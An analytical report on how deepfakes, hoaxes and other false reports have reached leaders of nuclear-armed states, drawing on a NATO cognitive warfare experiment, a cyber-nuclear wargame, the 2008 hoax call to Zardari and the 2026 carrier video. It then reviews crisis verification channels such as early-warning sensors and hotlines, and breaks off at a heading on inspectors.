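In late 2025, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection software, took part in a NATO experiment on cognitive warfare, the attempt to influence how an enemy thinks and decides. According to the company's account, Rauschenbach's *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, experienced operational planners worked through a fictional conflict with detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat. They also received false material that the company had designed, including a deepfake news video. Rauschenbach writes that the planners "repeatedly ignored accurate reporting in favor of a single fabricated video" and ordered military action against a fictional region.

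If this is accurate, these planners acted on the video even though they had better information than the public. That would be important evidence against a common reason for optimism, that leaders' better information makes them hard to fool.

But the strength of this evidence is hard to judge, because the account omits the number of planners and teams, how many ordered "military action", and what that action was. The term could cover anything from sending a patrol to bombing a city.

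It also mentions no comparison group. Some planners might have ordered the same action without the video, especially as people in a military exercise generally expect something to happen. The company also supplied hostile AI analysis tools as well as the false video, so without a group that had the tools but not the video, nobody can tell which misled the planners.

The account also doesn't describe any way to check the video. In a real headquarters, a planner could ask the intelligence staff why their reports contradicted the news. If the exercise allowed this, the interesting result would be how many planners asked. Otherwise, it tested how planners react to a video they can't verify.

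The company blames deepfakes combined with time pressure, but reports no group that had more time. It also concludes that armed forces urgently need automated detection tools like its own. The exercise did not test this either, because the account mentions no planners who had such a tool. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* goes further, concluding that experienced planners are no better than anyone else at detecting deepfakes. The company's account does not support this, since it describes no detection test and no civilian comparison group.

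NATO doesn't seem to have published its own results. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *CogWar Newsletter* (2026) describes the Innovation Continuum, the programme that included the exercise, only in general terms, as a way to develop and quickly adopt new ideas and technology. The command also says that its work on cognitive warfare will inform future war games and experiments, so it may be able to run a better test. The exercise is a warning that experienced planners can make this mistake, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would.

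### A wargame with nuclear choices

A controlled wargame can test decisions about nuclear weapons rigorously. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports one run between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams. It examined cyberattacks on the systems that governments use to control nuclear weapons, but the method would also suit research on false footage.

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State, with a head of state, ministers and advisers. In the first scenario, an equally strong nuclear power called Other State took over a disputed region. In the second, Other State invaded Our State, moved its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The teams chose their responses from a list ranging from economic incentives to a nuclear attack, and explained their plans in writing.

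The researchers randomly gave each team one of four versions of the game. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons. Some learned that Other State had such a weapon to use against them. Some were in both positions, and the rest were in neither. Everything else was the same, so differences between the groups should come from the cyber weapons or from chance.

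| Cyber weapons | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Our State only | 41% | 21% of 24 teams |
| Both countries | 38% | 11% of 26 teams |
| Other State only | 28% | 0% of 23 teams |
| Neither country | 28% | 0% of 24 teams |

The teams whose nuclear weapons were vulnerable to a cyberattack were cautious, and many of their players said the vulnerability made them more restrained. Many scholars had predicted the opposite, that fear of a cyberattack would push a country to use its nuclear weapons before it lost control of them. The teams that used nuclear weapons all had a cyber weapon, which Schneider and colleagues think made them overconfident that they could disarm the enemy.

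This result is a good reason to be careful with predictions about false footage. The prediction that a frightening video will make a leader strike first relies on similar reasoning and could be just as wrong. Danger could also come from changes in who or what can launch nuclear weapons. Some vulnerable teams protected their ability to retaliate by letting lower-level commanders, or an automatic system, launch them. A government worried about deepfakes of its own president might be tempted to do something similar.

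Games also hold people's attention better than surveys do. The researchers gave the same scenario to players in an online version of the game and to people taking a survey, and 97.5% of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73% of the survey group. More than half of the players were professionals with at least 15 years' experience, and the online players included a former head of state. The players still knew that nobody would die, so the game is better evidence about what changes decisions than about how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons.

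### What a test of false footage would need

A controlled test would give every team the same crisis and the same accurate intelligence, and vary only the public reports. One group would see no report of an attack. Others would get the same false report as text, as an old clip with a new caption, or as an AI-generated video. If the text misled as many teams as the video, the problem would be false reports in general. If the old clip misled as many teams as the AI-generated video, better AI would add little to the risk.

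The teams would also need realistic ways to check the report, such as calling a commander, requesting a satellite image or contacting the other government, each of which would use up some of their time. Giving some teams ten minutes and others several hours would test the claim that time pressure is what makes fakes dangerous. The researchers should record how likely each team thinks the attack is, both before and after checking, because a team might act on a report it doubts.

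Some teams should see genuine footage of a real attack. Otherwise, a team could get a perfect score by ignoring every video, even though doing so in a real crisis would mean missing true warnings. The players shouldn't know that the game is about fakes. Schneider and colleagues advertised their own game as a general "international crisis" game for a similar reason.

Their game had no live opponent, and each team made only one set of decisions per scenario. This made the teams easy to compare, but it would leave out one of the main dangers of false footage, that the other side misreads a precaution as preparation for an attack. Testing for that would require a second team that sees the first team's bombers disperse, without knowing why, and chooses a response.

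The main obstacle is the number of players. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many teams in each group:

7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of teams in the two groups that take the action. If false footage raised the share of teams that used nuclear weapons from 10% to 20%, the researchers would need about 196 teams per group, or nearly 2,000 players across both groups in teams of five. If it raised the share that went on nuclear alert from 30% to 50%, they would need about 90 teams per group. Alerts are therefore more practical to measure, and they matter in their own right because the other side can see them.

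Simulations in which AI models play the leaders would be much cheaper, but they can't measure this risk. They test how a model responds to a description of a crisis, and its choices may differ from those of frightened people who have just watched a video.

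## Documented cases of false reports reaching national leaders

Leaders of nuclear-armed states have received false reports during real crises. In the known cases involving false footage, they only asked questions or made statements. A hoax phone call led to a more dangerous response in November 2008, when Pakistan reportedly put its air force on alert during a crisis with India.

### The burning aircraft carrier

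On 16 March 2026, in the third week of the second war with Iran, President Trump told reporters that Iran was using AI to spread disinformation. One of his examples was footage of the American aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire. According to the White House transcript, *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), Trump said that he called "the General" and told him, "It looks like it's burning down." By Trump's account, the general replied that it wasn't, and that "not a bullet was ever fired at it". The general was probably Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, because he is the only general the transcript's endnote lists among the people Trump referred to.

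Nobody has established which of several videos Trump saw. *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire* (Duke, 2026) examined a 13-second clip that had been online since 23 June 2025, when users claimed it showed an Iranian attack during the previous war. Duke thought it probably came from the video game Arma 3 but couldn't be certain. *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (Tuquero, 2026) examined a different clip, in which the planes had unrealistic shapes and the markings on the flight deck didn't match photographs of the ship. Such errors are typical of AI-generated video, and CNN's Dale, in *Trump’s barrage of false or unproven claims about the Iran war*, describes the carrier fakes as AI-generated. A post claiming that Iran had sunk the ship had 8 million views by midday on 2 March.

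Lead Stories' *Video Does Not Prove Iranian Missile Struck Or Sunk USS Abraham Lincoln* (2026) reports that another version was already online on 28 February, the first day of the war. A weaker source, MEAWW's *Is the video showing USS Abraham Lincoln on fire after Iranian attack*, identifies one more clip as real footage of a 2020 fire on another American warship, the Bonhomme Richard. Trump blamed AI, but he may have seen footage from a video game or of an old fire.

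The date of the call is also unknown. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, denied on X on 1 March that any missile had hit the carrier, so the correct information was already public if Trump called after that. He could have called as late as the weekend before he told the story, because Iran's armed forces claimed again on 14 March that they had "neutralized" the ship, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026). Trump needed one phone call to correct the report, but he didn't say how long he had waited before making it.

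Trump is the only source for the conversation, and Dale warns that Trump has a long history of describing private conversations that never happened. At the same event, Trump claimed that a former president had told him he regretted not attacking Iran. Aides to all four living former presidents told CNN that none of the four had spoken to Trump since the war began. The carrier story is easier to believe, since someone inventing a conversation would be less likely to cast himself as the one who needed correcting.

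Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video* (2026) rightly says the episode raises serious questions about what the president absorbs and believes on social media. But Trump also responded to a frightening video as a leader should, by asking someone who would know. There is no public sign that he ordered anything because of it, but American forces were already bombing Iran heavily, so an extra strike ordered in anger would have been hard to notice.

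The answer Trump remembered may also have given him a new false belief, that Iran had not fired at the carrier. Central Command said of the attack that "the missiles launched didn't even come close", which means that Iran did fire. But Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that the ship "was not even shot at" because Iran knew better. A leader who thinks an enemy didn't dare to shoot will judge the strength of deterrence differently from one who knows that it shot and missed.

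### Real events that Trump called fake

Trump listed the carrier alongside real events. He said that Iran's "kamikaze boats" did not exist and that AI had generated the pictures of them. *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (Cai, 2026) reports that Reuters had verified images, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, in which explosive-laden Iranian boats appeared to attack two fuel tankers. At least one crew member died.

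Trump reasoned partly that the United States would have destroyed such boats if they were real. "If they did exist, we'd hit them," he said on 15 March, according to Senate Democrats' transcript *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). In the same conversation, he asked other countries to send ships to the Strait of Hormuz, where such boats would endanger them.

Trump also said that a rally of 250,000 people in support of Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was "totally AI generated" and never took place. A brief search by Reuters found no Western report that used the figure of 250,000, but Reuters and many other news organisations had published photographs of crowds in Tehran after Khamenei's appointment, Cai writes. Trump said that the rally had surprised him at first, because he knew how much Iranians hated their leaders, and that he had "found out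 today" it was fake. He didn't say who had told him. If an aide did, he received wrong or exaggerated information about the rally through the same process that had correctly informed him about the carrier.

This is an example of the liar's dividend, whether or not Trump believed what he said. The carrier video was fake, which made it easier to dismiss the boats and the crowds as well. It gave Trump a way to deny Iranian successes and attack the press, and he suggested that media outlets should face treason charges for spreading the carrier story. When CNN asked for examples, the White House sent links to an Israeli, a Turkish and a Saudi outlet that had quoted Iranian claims about the ship. None of them had used the fake videos, and among American outlets, Dale could find only ones that had debunked them.

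In a nuclear crisis, dismissing real evidence could be as dangerous as believing false evidence. A president who thinks an enemy's weapons are computer graphics may take risks he would otherwise avoid, and one who thinks the enemy government's public support is fake may expect that government to collapse under a little more pressure.

### Pakistan's ministers

The clearest case of a false report producing a nuclear threat involved a written article, published by a website called AWD News on 20 December 2016. In it, Israel's defence minister supposedly threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria (NDTV, relaying The New York Times). Three days later Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too" (RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government).

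Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter the next day that the report was "entirely false". The story had attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who was no longer defence minister, an error Pakistan's foreign ministry could have spotted quickly. Pakistani officials criticised Asif, and one at the foreign ministry told the Financial Times that the episode highlighted a "double risk", according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*.

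A quick web search might not have helped Asif. *Fake News, Real Consequences*, from NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, describes a search for a false story about the United States moving nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. The first result was the false story, and the denials were further down. Asking the Israeli government would have been more reliable, though doing so in a public reply on Twitter is risky.

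Lee Foster, an analyst at the cybersecurity company FireEye, later linked AWD News to an Iranian influence operation, according to The Express Tribune. If Foster was right, a single article of Iranian propaganda led one nuclear-armed state to threaten another. But there is no sign that Pakistan moved any weapons or that Israel took the threat seriously, and the two countries weren't in a crisis at the time. A similar message from an Indian minister in May 2025, during the conflict with Pakistan, would have been much more alarming.

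During that conflict, CNN asked Asif for evidence that Pakistan had shot down Indian fighter jets. "It's all over social media," he replied, according to The Juggernaut's *This Conflict's Disinformation is Out of Control*. This was a poor answer, because photographs of old crashes were circulating as proof of the same claim. But it isn't good evidence that fakes had deceived him. Pakistan probably had shot down some Indian aircraft, and a defence minister would have had the air force's own reports. He may have pointed to social media because he had nothing else he was willing to show on television.

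Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar reportedly quoted a fabricated newspaper page in Pakistan's Senate the same month. This case is unconfirmed and much less well documented than Asif's tweet. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that American and Pakistani leaders have "reacted to and pushed AI-generated imagery online", but it doesn't name the leaders or the images. If Dar did quote the page, a fake got past his staff and into a prepared setting, which is more worrying than a careless tweet.

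### The hoax call to President Zardari

On 26 November 2008 gunmen began a series of attacks in Mumbai that killed 171 people, by the count at the time, and India blamed Pakistani militants. Late on 28 November, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a phone call from a man who said he was India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. Zardari was conciliatory, but the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan immediately acted against those behind the attacks, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which revealed the story a week later.

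Pakistan's procedure for such calls required staff to write down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the diplomatic mission and then call back. Dawn's sources said senior members of the president's staff skipped all of these steps because of the tension over Mumbai.

Pakistan then prepared for a possible war. The prime minister hurried back to the capital. The air force went on its highest alert, and jets flew patrols with live ammunition. Security officials told journalists that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. One senior official denied that this was panic, telling Dawn that "it was not possible to take any chances". These steps were precautions, but an Indian commander who didn't know about the call could have seen them as preparation for an attack.

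Pakistani officials phoned the Americans, and US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice called Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had made the threat. He said he hadn't. Calm returned by late Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the hoax. *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) confirms that India learned from "friends from third countries" what Zardari believed.

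Pakistan could have found out what India meant more quickly through its foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, who was in Delhi that evening and had spoken to the real Mukherjee by phone the same day. Instead, it sent the air force chief's plane to bring him home early.

According to Dawn, the caller also tried to reach Rice, but American checks on his identity stopped him. The office he fooled had suspended its checks. AI can now copy a minister's voice, which would make a hoax like this more convincing, but calling back on a known number would still expose it.

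Several details remain disputed. Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, said that staff had verified the call and that caller ID showed an official number at India's foreign ministry, but she avoided saying whether the caller was Mukherjee (Dawn, 2008). India told the Americans that the call had not come from the ministry's phones and hinted that someone had manipulated the caller ID. According to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, Dawn named the hoaxer a year later as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who supposedly used a mobile phone in his prison cell.

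The hoax may not have been the only cause of the alert. Pakistani officials also told journalists that India had put its air force on high alert. USINPAC, an Indian-American lobby group, summarises Rice's memoir as tracing Pakistan's alarm to the real conversation between Mukherjee and Qureshi, which it calls hard-hitting. Both men publicly said that conversation included no threats, though they had good reason to calm tensions. But a diplomat with knowledge of the phone calls told Reuters that Dawn's report of the hoax was true (RFE/RL). The hoax call most likely turned a general fear of an Indian attack into a belief that one was coming.

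Rice nearly misread the situation too. NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab* reports that a White House aide told her the Pakistanis were saying India had warned them it had decided to go to war. This didn't match what Indian officials had been telling her. But when she couldn't reach Mukherjee, she wondered whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war.

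On 1 December, three days after the hoax, an Indian foreign ministry official wrongly told US diplomats that Mukherjee had phoned Zardari. India's national security adviser contradicted this later that day, and the official corrected the account on 3 December. The American ambassador suspected an innocent mistake. Mukherjee's office had prepared notes in case Zardari called, and the official had probably assumed that the conversation took place. A government that checks a report with its rival may likewise receive wrong information by mistake.

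### Outcomes of the known cases

The table sorts the cases by the most serious outcome. It includes Putin's claim in December 2025 that Ukraine had attacked his residence with drones. That claim reached Trump by phone. The table leaves out the deepfake of Zelensky, which was aimed at Ukrainians, and the claims Russia made in calls about a dirty bomb, which Western ministers rejected.

| Outcome | Leader | False report | Response | Correction |
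|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | Asif, December 2016 | Fabricated article | Nuclear warning to Israel on Twitter | Israel's defence ministry, the next day |
| Statement only | Asif, May 2025 | Unspecified social media posts | Cited them as proof of downed jets | None known |
| Statement only (unconfirmed) | Dar, May 2025 | Fabricated newspaper page | Reportedly quoted it in the Senate | Unknown |
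| Statement only | Trump, December 2025 | Putin's account of a drone attack | Said he was "very angry" | Trump publicly rejected the claim six days later |
| Statement only | Trump, by March 2026 | Video of a burning carrier | Called a general, later accused Iran and the media | The general, during the call |
| Alert | Zardari, November 2008 | Hoax phone call | Air force on highest alert, armed patrols | Mukherjee, through Rice, within about 24 hours |
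| Use of force | No known case | | | |

In spring 2026, the United States planned to intercept a Chinese ship after a faulty intelligence report written with AI. This is the closest known case to the last row, though it involved a written report rather than a video.

The two phone calls probably had more influence than the videos because of who seemed to be speaking. A foreign minister who makes a threat is stating what his government will do, while someone has to interpret a clip from a stranger's account. The calls were also private. Thousands of people could see that the deck in the carrier video was wrong, but only Mukherjee and his staff could say that he hadn't phoned Zardari, and they didn't know about the call.

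Six cases, one of them unconfirmed, are far too few to estimate how often false reports lead to alerts. The cases also differ in ways other than the type of report. The call to Zardari came days after a massacre, whereas Asif's tweet came at a quiet time, so a video might also have caused an alert in Islamabad in 2008.

### Why the record is incomplete

Alerts are usually secret. In 2008, people in Islamabad could hear fighter jets overhead one Saturday morning, but Dawn wrote that none of them would have known the jets were on patrol with live weapons. The public learned the reason only because diplomats and officials talked to a newspaper. There could have been a similar alert in May 2025 or March 2026 that the public still doesn't know about.

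Successful checks are just as easy to miss. If an aide recognises a fake before it reaches the president, there is usually nothing to announce, and the aide may have forgotten it a month later. The hoaxer's failure to reach Rice became public only because he got through to Zardari. False reports therefore get through less often than the known cases suggest, though the alerts that follow when one does are probably undercounted.

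Unrecorded nuclear alerts matter more for judging the risk than unrecorded checks that stopped false footage. Learning that aides had discarded a hundred fake videos would be reassuring, but a single secret nuclear alert caused by one would outweigh that.

Uses of force are harder to hide than alerts, so the table's empty last row is better evidence than the row above it, which lists one alert. But a government can conceal why it attacked. If a false video had persuaded a commander to add a target during the four days of fighting in May 2025, the resulting strike would have looked like any other.

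When details of these cases do become public, it is often years later. The confusion inside India's foreign ministry is known from confidential American cables obtained by WikiLeaks, and Rice described her fears in her memoir. The Stimson Center's *The Unfinished Crisis* (2012), a detailed account of American diplomacy after the Mumbai attacks, appeared more than three years after them and still anticipated additions from first-person accounts and newly released details. Such material has had much less time to appear about the conflicts of 2025 and 2026.

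The people who reveal these stories also have their own reasons for telling them. Trump told the carrier story to accuse Iran and the press of lying. In 2008 Mukherjee accused Pakistan of leaking the hoax story, according to Reuters' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008). Rehman blamed a briefing by a neighbouring country's official in Islamabad, but Dawn replied that its reporter hadn't been there.

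Most of the cases also involve leaders who talk a lot in public. Trump and Asif account for four of the six, and both post on social media and answer reporters' questions without much preparation. No case involves a Chinese or North Korean leader, probably more because outsiders know little about those governments than because those governments check their information well.

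## How governments check reports during a nuclear crisis

A state can quickly check claims about its own forces. It has more trouble checking claims about the other side's forces, and it can hardly check claims about the other side's intentions at all. President Trump, for example, could find out whether an American carrier was burning by calling a general. But when President Zardari needed to know in 2008 whether India was about to attack, no Pakistani general could have told him for certain.

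The table lists the official channels, roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are approximate and assume that the channel is working.

| Channel | Typical time | What it can settle | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander concerned | Minutes | Whether the state's own ship, base or unit has been hit | The link is down, or the commander is mistaken or hiding a loss |
| Early-warning satellites and radars | About a minute for satellites, several more for radars | Whether missiles are in the air | Sensor and computer errors |
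| Reconnaissance and intercepted signals | Minutes to days | Where the other side's forces are and what its officers are saying | Cloud, decoys, gaps in coverage, misread conversations |
| Hotlines | Minutes to hours | What the other government says it is doing | Nobody calls, or the other side lies or doesn't know |
| Allied and third-party intelligence | Hours | Events that the state's own sensors missed | The ally is wrong, holds something back or has its own aims |
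| International inspectors | Days to weeks | Whether there is undeclared nuclear material at a site | The host refuses access, or the decision can't wait |

### Commanders and early-warning sensors

A commander's report is the best check on a supposed loss because the unit itself can answer. It is less reliable about damage to the enemy, since an air defence crew may believe it has shot down a jet that flew home. If a video shows a base in flames and nobody there answers the phone, the attack may be real or the line may be down.

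Early-warning systems detect missile launches. American satellites carry infrared sensors that pick up the heat of a missile's exhaust within about a minute. Radars on the ground then track the missile by bouncing radio waves off it, but they can't detect anything below the horizon, so they don't pick up a missile from another continent until several minutes after launch.

The United States looks for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a rule called dual phenomenology. Sunlight can trigger a false alarm in an infrared sensor, and in 1960 the rising moon triggered one in a radar in Greenland, but neither is likely to affect both kinds of sensor. If the satellites gave a false alarm on one day in 100 and the radars on one day in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would give one on the same day about once every 270 years.

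On 9 November 1979 an error got around this protection. Screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter jets took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without Jimmy Carter on board. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and established within minutes that the attack wasn't real. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computers.

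The sensors had worked properly in 1979. The fault was in the computers that displayed the warnings, so the officers had to check the original readings to find it. The American reaction was also visible abroad. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter within days to complain about the danger of such errors.

In the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, the sensors themselves were wrong. A satellite system reported one American missile and then four more, apparently because it had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, dismissed the warning because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and because he didn't trust the new system. He had to decide before ground radars, the best cross-check, could have detected a real attack. The radars later confirmed that there were no missiles.

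Neither alarm involved viral footage. Both are evidence that official systems make frightening mistakes on their own, and that a separate source can catch those mistakes in time. A video of a launch is a poor substitute for such a source, because whoever posted it may be reacting to rumours of the same alarm.

AI could weaken the cross-check if one program combined all the sensor data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a discussion among more than 60 specialists, warns that using AI to merge data from early-warning sites may increase the risk of accidental error. As in 1979, officers would need to see the original readings. They would also need time to check them, but the Stanley Foundation's *Three Tweets to Midnight* estimates that a leader might have four minutes or less to decide in some scenarios.

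### Reconnaissance and intercepted signals

Early-warning sensors can't detect a convoy on a road, so governments look for one with satellites, aircraft and drones that take pictures, and with stations that intercept radio and phone traffic. A satellite may not pass over the road for hours, and cloud can block an ordinary camera. Radar satellites can take images through cloud, but a decoy launcher may still look real.

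The Stanley Foundation argued in 2017 that public sources matter little to national intelligence services, because their own equipment gives them sharper pictures and more confidence. This is a good reason to doubt that a viral clip would fool the US government about Russian missile launchers, but the argument is weaker for governments with fewer satellites.

Intercepted conversations are the closest governments come to a direct check on intentions. The Stimson Center notes that, according to Indian media, Indian intelligence intercepted messages after India's strikes of 10 May 2025 suggesting that Pakistan feared attacks on its command systems. If that's accurate, India learned that Pakistan might be expecting something worse than the strikes it had just suffered. But officers discuss many plans that their leaders never approve, so an intercept showing that someone is considering an attack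 doesn't establish that one is coming.

### The line between India's and Pakistan's armies

India's and Pakistan's directors general of military operations (DGMOs), the senior officers who plan and run their armies' operations, share a dedicated phone line. Singh (2025), of the Hindustan Times, writes that a major or lieutenant colonel is always on duty at the Indian end, in New Delhi. When that officer picks up the receiver, a phone rings about 700 kilometres away at Pakistan's army headquarters in Rawalpindi, and a duty officer there answers.

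India and Pakistan have a scheduled hotline call every Tuesday at 10 a.m., according to Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline*. They mostly discuss activity along the Line of Control. Sethi (2024) reports in *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications* that they also used the hotline in October 2011, after an Indian army helicopter strayed into Pakistani territory in bad weather, and that it helped them restore a ceasefire in 2021.

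Routine calls are easier than urgent ones. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's Director General of Military Operations (DGMO) from 1993 to 1995 and later the country's ruler, indicated that calls made "as needed" didn't work so well, according to Arms Control Wonk's *DGMO* (2011). An unscheduled call can look like an admission of guilt or weakness, and someone senior usually has to approve it.

India and Pakistan used their military hotline from the first night of the May 2025 conflict. *How India, Pak Arrived At A Truce* (Jacob, 2025) reports that India's director general of military operations called his Pakistani counterpart at 1:30 a.m. on 7 May, as soon as India's strikes had ended, to say that India had hit terrorist infrastructure. Pakistan could compare that claim with reports from the places India had struck, but it couldn't check whether India planned more strikes.

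On 10 May 2025, Pakistan's director general of military operations, Major General Kashif Abdullah, sent a hotline message to his Indian counterpart, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, according to The Week's *Hotline message sent to Pak DGMO highlighting violation of May 10 understanding* (2025). The two generals began talking at 3:35 p.m. and agreed to stop all firing on land, at sea and in the air from 5 p.m.

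Within hours of the agreement, there were violations along the border. Open Magazine reports that India sent a hotline message threatening a "fierce and punitive" response if they happened again, and that the violations stopped. Without the hotline, each army would have had to guess whether a few local units were firing or the other government had abandoned the agreement.

The two governments still disagree about who wanted the ceasefire. Ghai said Abdullah had proposed that they "cease hostilities", according to The Financial Express' *Indian military warns Pakistan against ceasefire violations*. Pakistan's military spokesman said Pakistan never requested a ceasefire, according to the Afghan news agency Pajhwok. Because the conversation was private, each government could tell its public a more flattering story, and the agreement survived despite their conflicting accounts.

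India and Pakistan also have political hotlines. They set one up between their prime ministers in 1989 and agreed in 2004 to add special lines between their foreign ministries. Sethi says the prime ministers used theirs early in the Kargil conflict of 1999, but not in the 2019 crisis. That year, Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, sent his request to talk to Modi through diplomats.

### The missile that India fired by accident

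On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's air force detected it at 6:43 p.m., according to the military statement reprinted in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). The missile came down about seven minutes later near the city of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody.

India reportedly didn't use the DGMO line to explain the launch. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed people who said Indian air force officials concentrated on shutting down the missile systems to prevent another launch. Pakistan waited for an explanation, then announced the incident itself the next evening. India acknowledged the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened.

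Some Indian sources claimed that India had told Pakistan earlier. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Pakistani think tank CASS, replies that no official Indian statement mentions such a message, and asks India to publish the time and the offices involved. Sethi and the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) also conclude that the hotlines went unused. A year earlier, the two DGMOs had promised to use their hotline to resolve "any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding".

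India's silence could have been very dangerous. Bloomberg's sources said that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment indicated that something was amiss. If so, Pakistan decided not to retaliate based on its own analysis, without hearing from India. The sources are anonymous, and the Pakistani military was calm in public, saying that the missile was certainly unarmed and leaving India to explain it. But the Indian government later told a court that the accident could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

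A call could hardly have arrived before the missile landed, but it could have helped Pakistan decide what to do next. The line connects the two armies, so India's air force would first have had to tell the army what it had done. An early explanation might also have been incomplete. India at first blamed a "technical malfunction" during maintenance. Its inquiry later found that three officers had deviated from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed them, according to Kadidal (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes. Even so, India could truthfully have told Pakistan on the first evening that it had fired the missile by mistake, and that would have been useful.

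Pakistan had some advantages that night. There was only one missile, relations were fairly calm, and the ceasefire in Kashmir was holding. The same accident on 9 May 2025 would have looked like part of an attack.

### Lines between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line in 1963. It began as a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, because written messages are easier to translate accurately and less likely to include a hasty remark. Since 1988 the two countries have also run nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange formal notices about missile launches and other military activities.

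After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American and Russian militaries opened another line to prevent accidental clashes. In November 2022, Reuters reported that they had used it only once apart from tests, when the United States called about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine. Ministers and generals had used other channels for their calls about the supposed dirty bomb. Little is public about later use of the line, so the two militaries may have used it again since.

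The risk reduction centres proved useful in November 2024, when Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman said Russia had sent the United States an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed it had received notice. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, so without the warning, American officers tracking it could have had much more reason for alarm. The spokesman had said a day earlier that the special line between the two presidents was not in use.

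A hotline works only if an official decides to call, and that official may be frightened or embarrassed. Automatic notices avoid this problem. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but it doesn't cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos, and nobody can give advance notice of an accidental launch.

### What the Americans knew in May 2025

An ally or a neutral power may have better sensors than either side in a crisis, and both sides may listen to it more readily than to each other. In 2008 Rice exposed the hoax call to Zardari by asking India about it. In May 2025 American intelligence was important again, although its contents are still secret.

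On 8 May Vice President Vance said the conflict was "fundamentally none of our business". By the next morning in Washington, new intelligence had changed the administration's approach. Treene reports in *Vance called Indian prime minister to encourage ceasefire talks* that officials called the information critical in persuading Vance, Secretary of State Rubio and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles to get more involved.

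India has since published its version of Vance's call to Modi that night. According to *English Translation of Foreign Secretary's statement on the telephone conversation* (Consulate General of India, San Francisco, 2025), Vance warned that Pakistan might launch a major attack, and Modi replied that India would respond even more strongly. This supports the theory that the Americans had seen Pakistani preparations. But it is the Indian government's account, and Vance may not have told Modi everything that worried the US government.

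The call also illustrates a danger of sharing intelligence. A third party that passes on a warning can't control what the recipient does with it. A leader who learns that an attack is coming may prepare for it, try to prevent it by diplomacy, or strike first. India bombed Pakistani air bases within hours of Vance's call, but it says it was answering a Pakistani attack, and nothing public suggests that the warning caused the strikes.

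A bluff can also be aimed at a third party. The Stimson Center notes that in some earlier crises Pakistan seems to have changed the readiness of its nuclear forces mainly to signal to the Americans. In such a case, an American analyst could correctly conclude that weapons had moved but misjudge why.

American officials talked to both sides. A post by Rubio in the White House's *ICYMI* names Pakistan's army chief, India's foreign minister and both countries' national security advisers (NSAs). But India didn't want the Americans to vouch for Pakistan. The promise to stop had to come from Pakistan's director general of military operations (DGMO) himself, "not the Americans, not their NSA, no back channel", according to unnamed Indian sources in Jammu Links News' *India insisted on direct communication between the DGMOs, rejecting any third-party assurances*.

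India had practical as well as political reasons to insist on this. Rubio could report what Pakistan's leaders had told him, but Abdullah could pass orders to the army doing the shooting. India officially says that the United States did not mediate, while the Stimson Center credits the Americans with a major role in the final hours. Both could be partly right if American pressure brought the two sides to the phone and the generals settled the terms.

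### Inspectors

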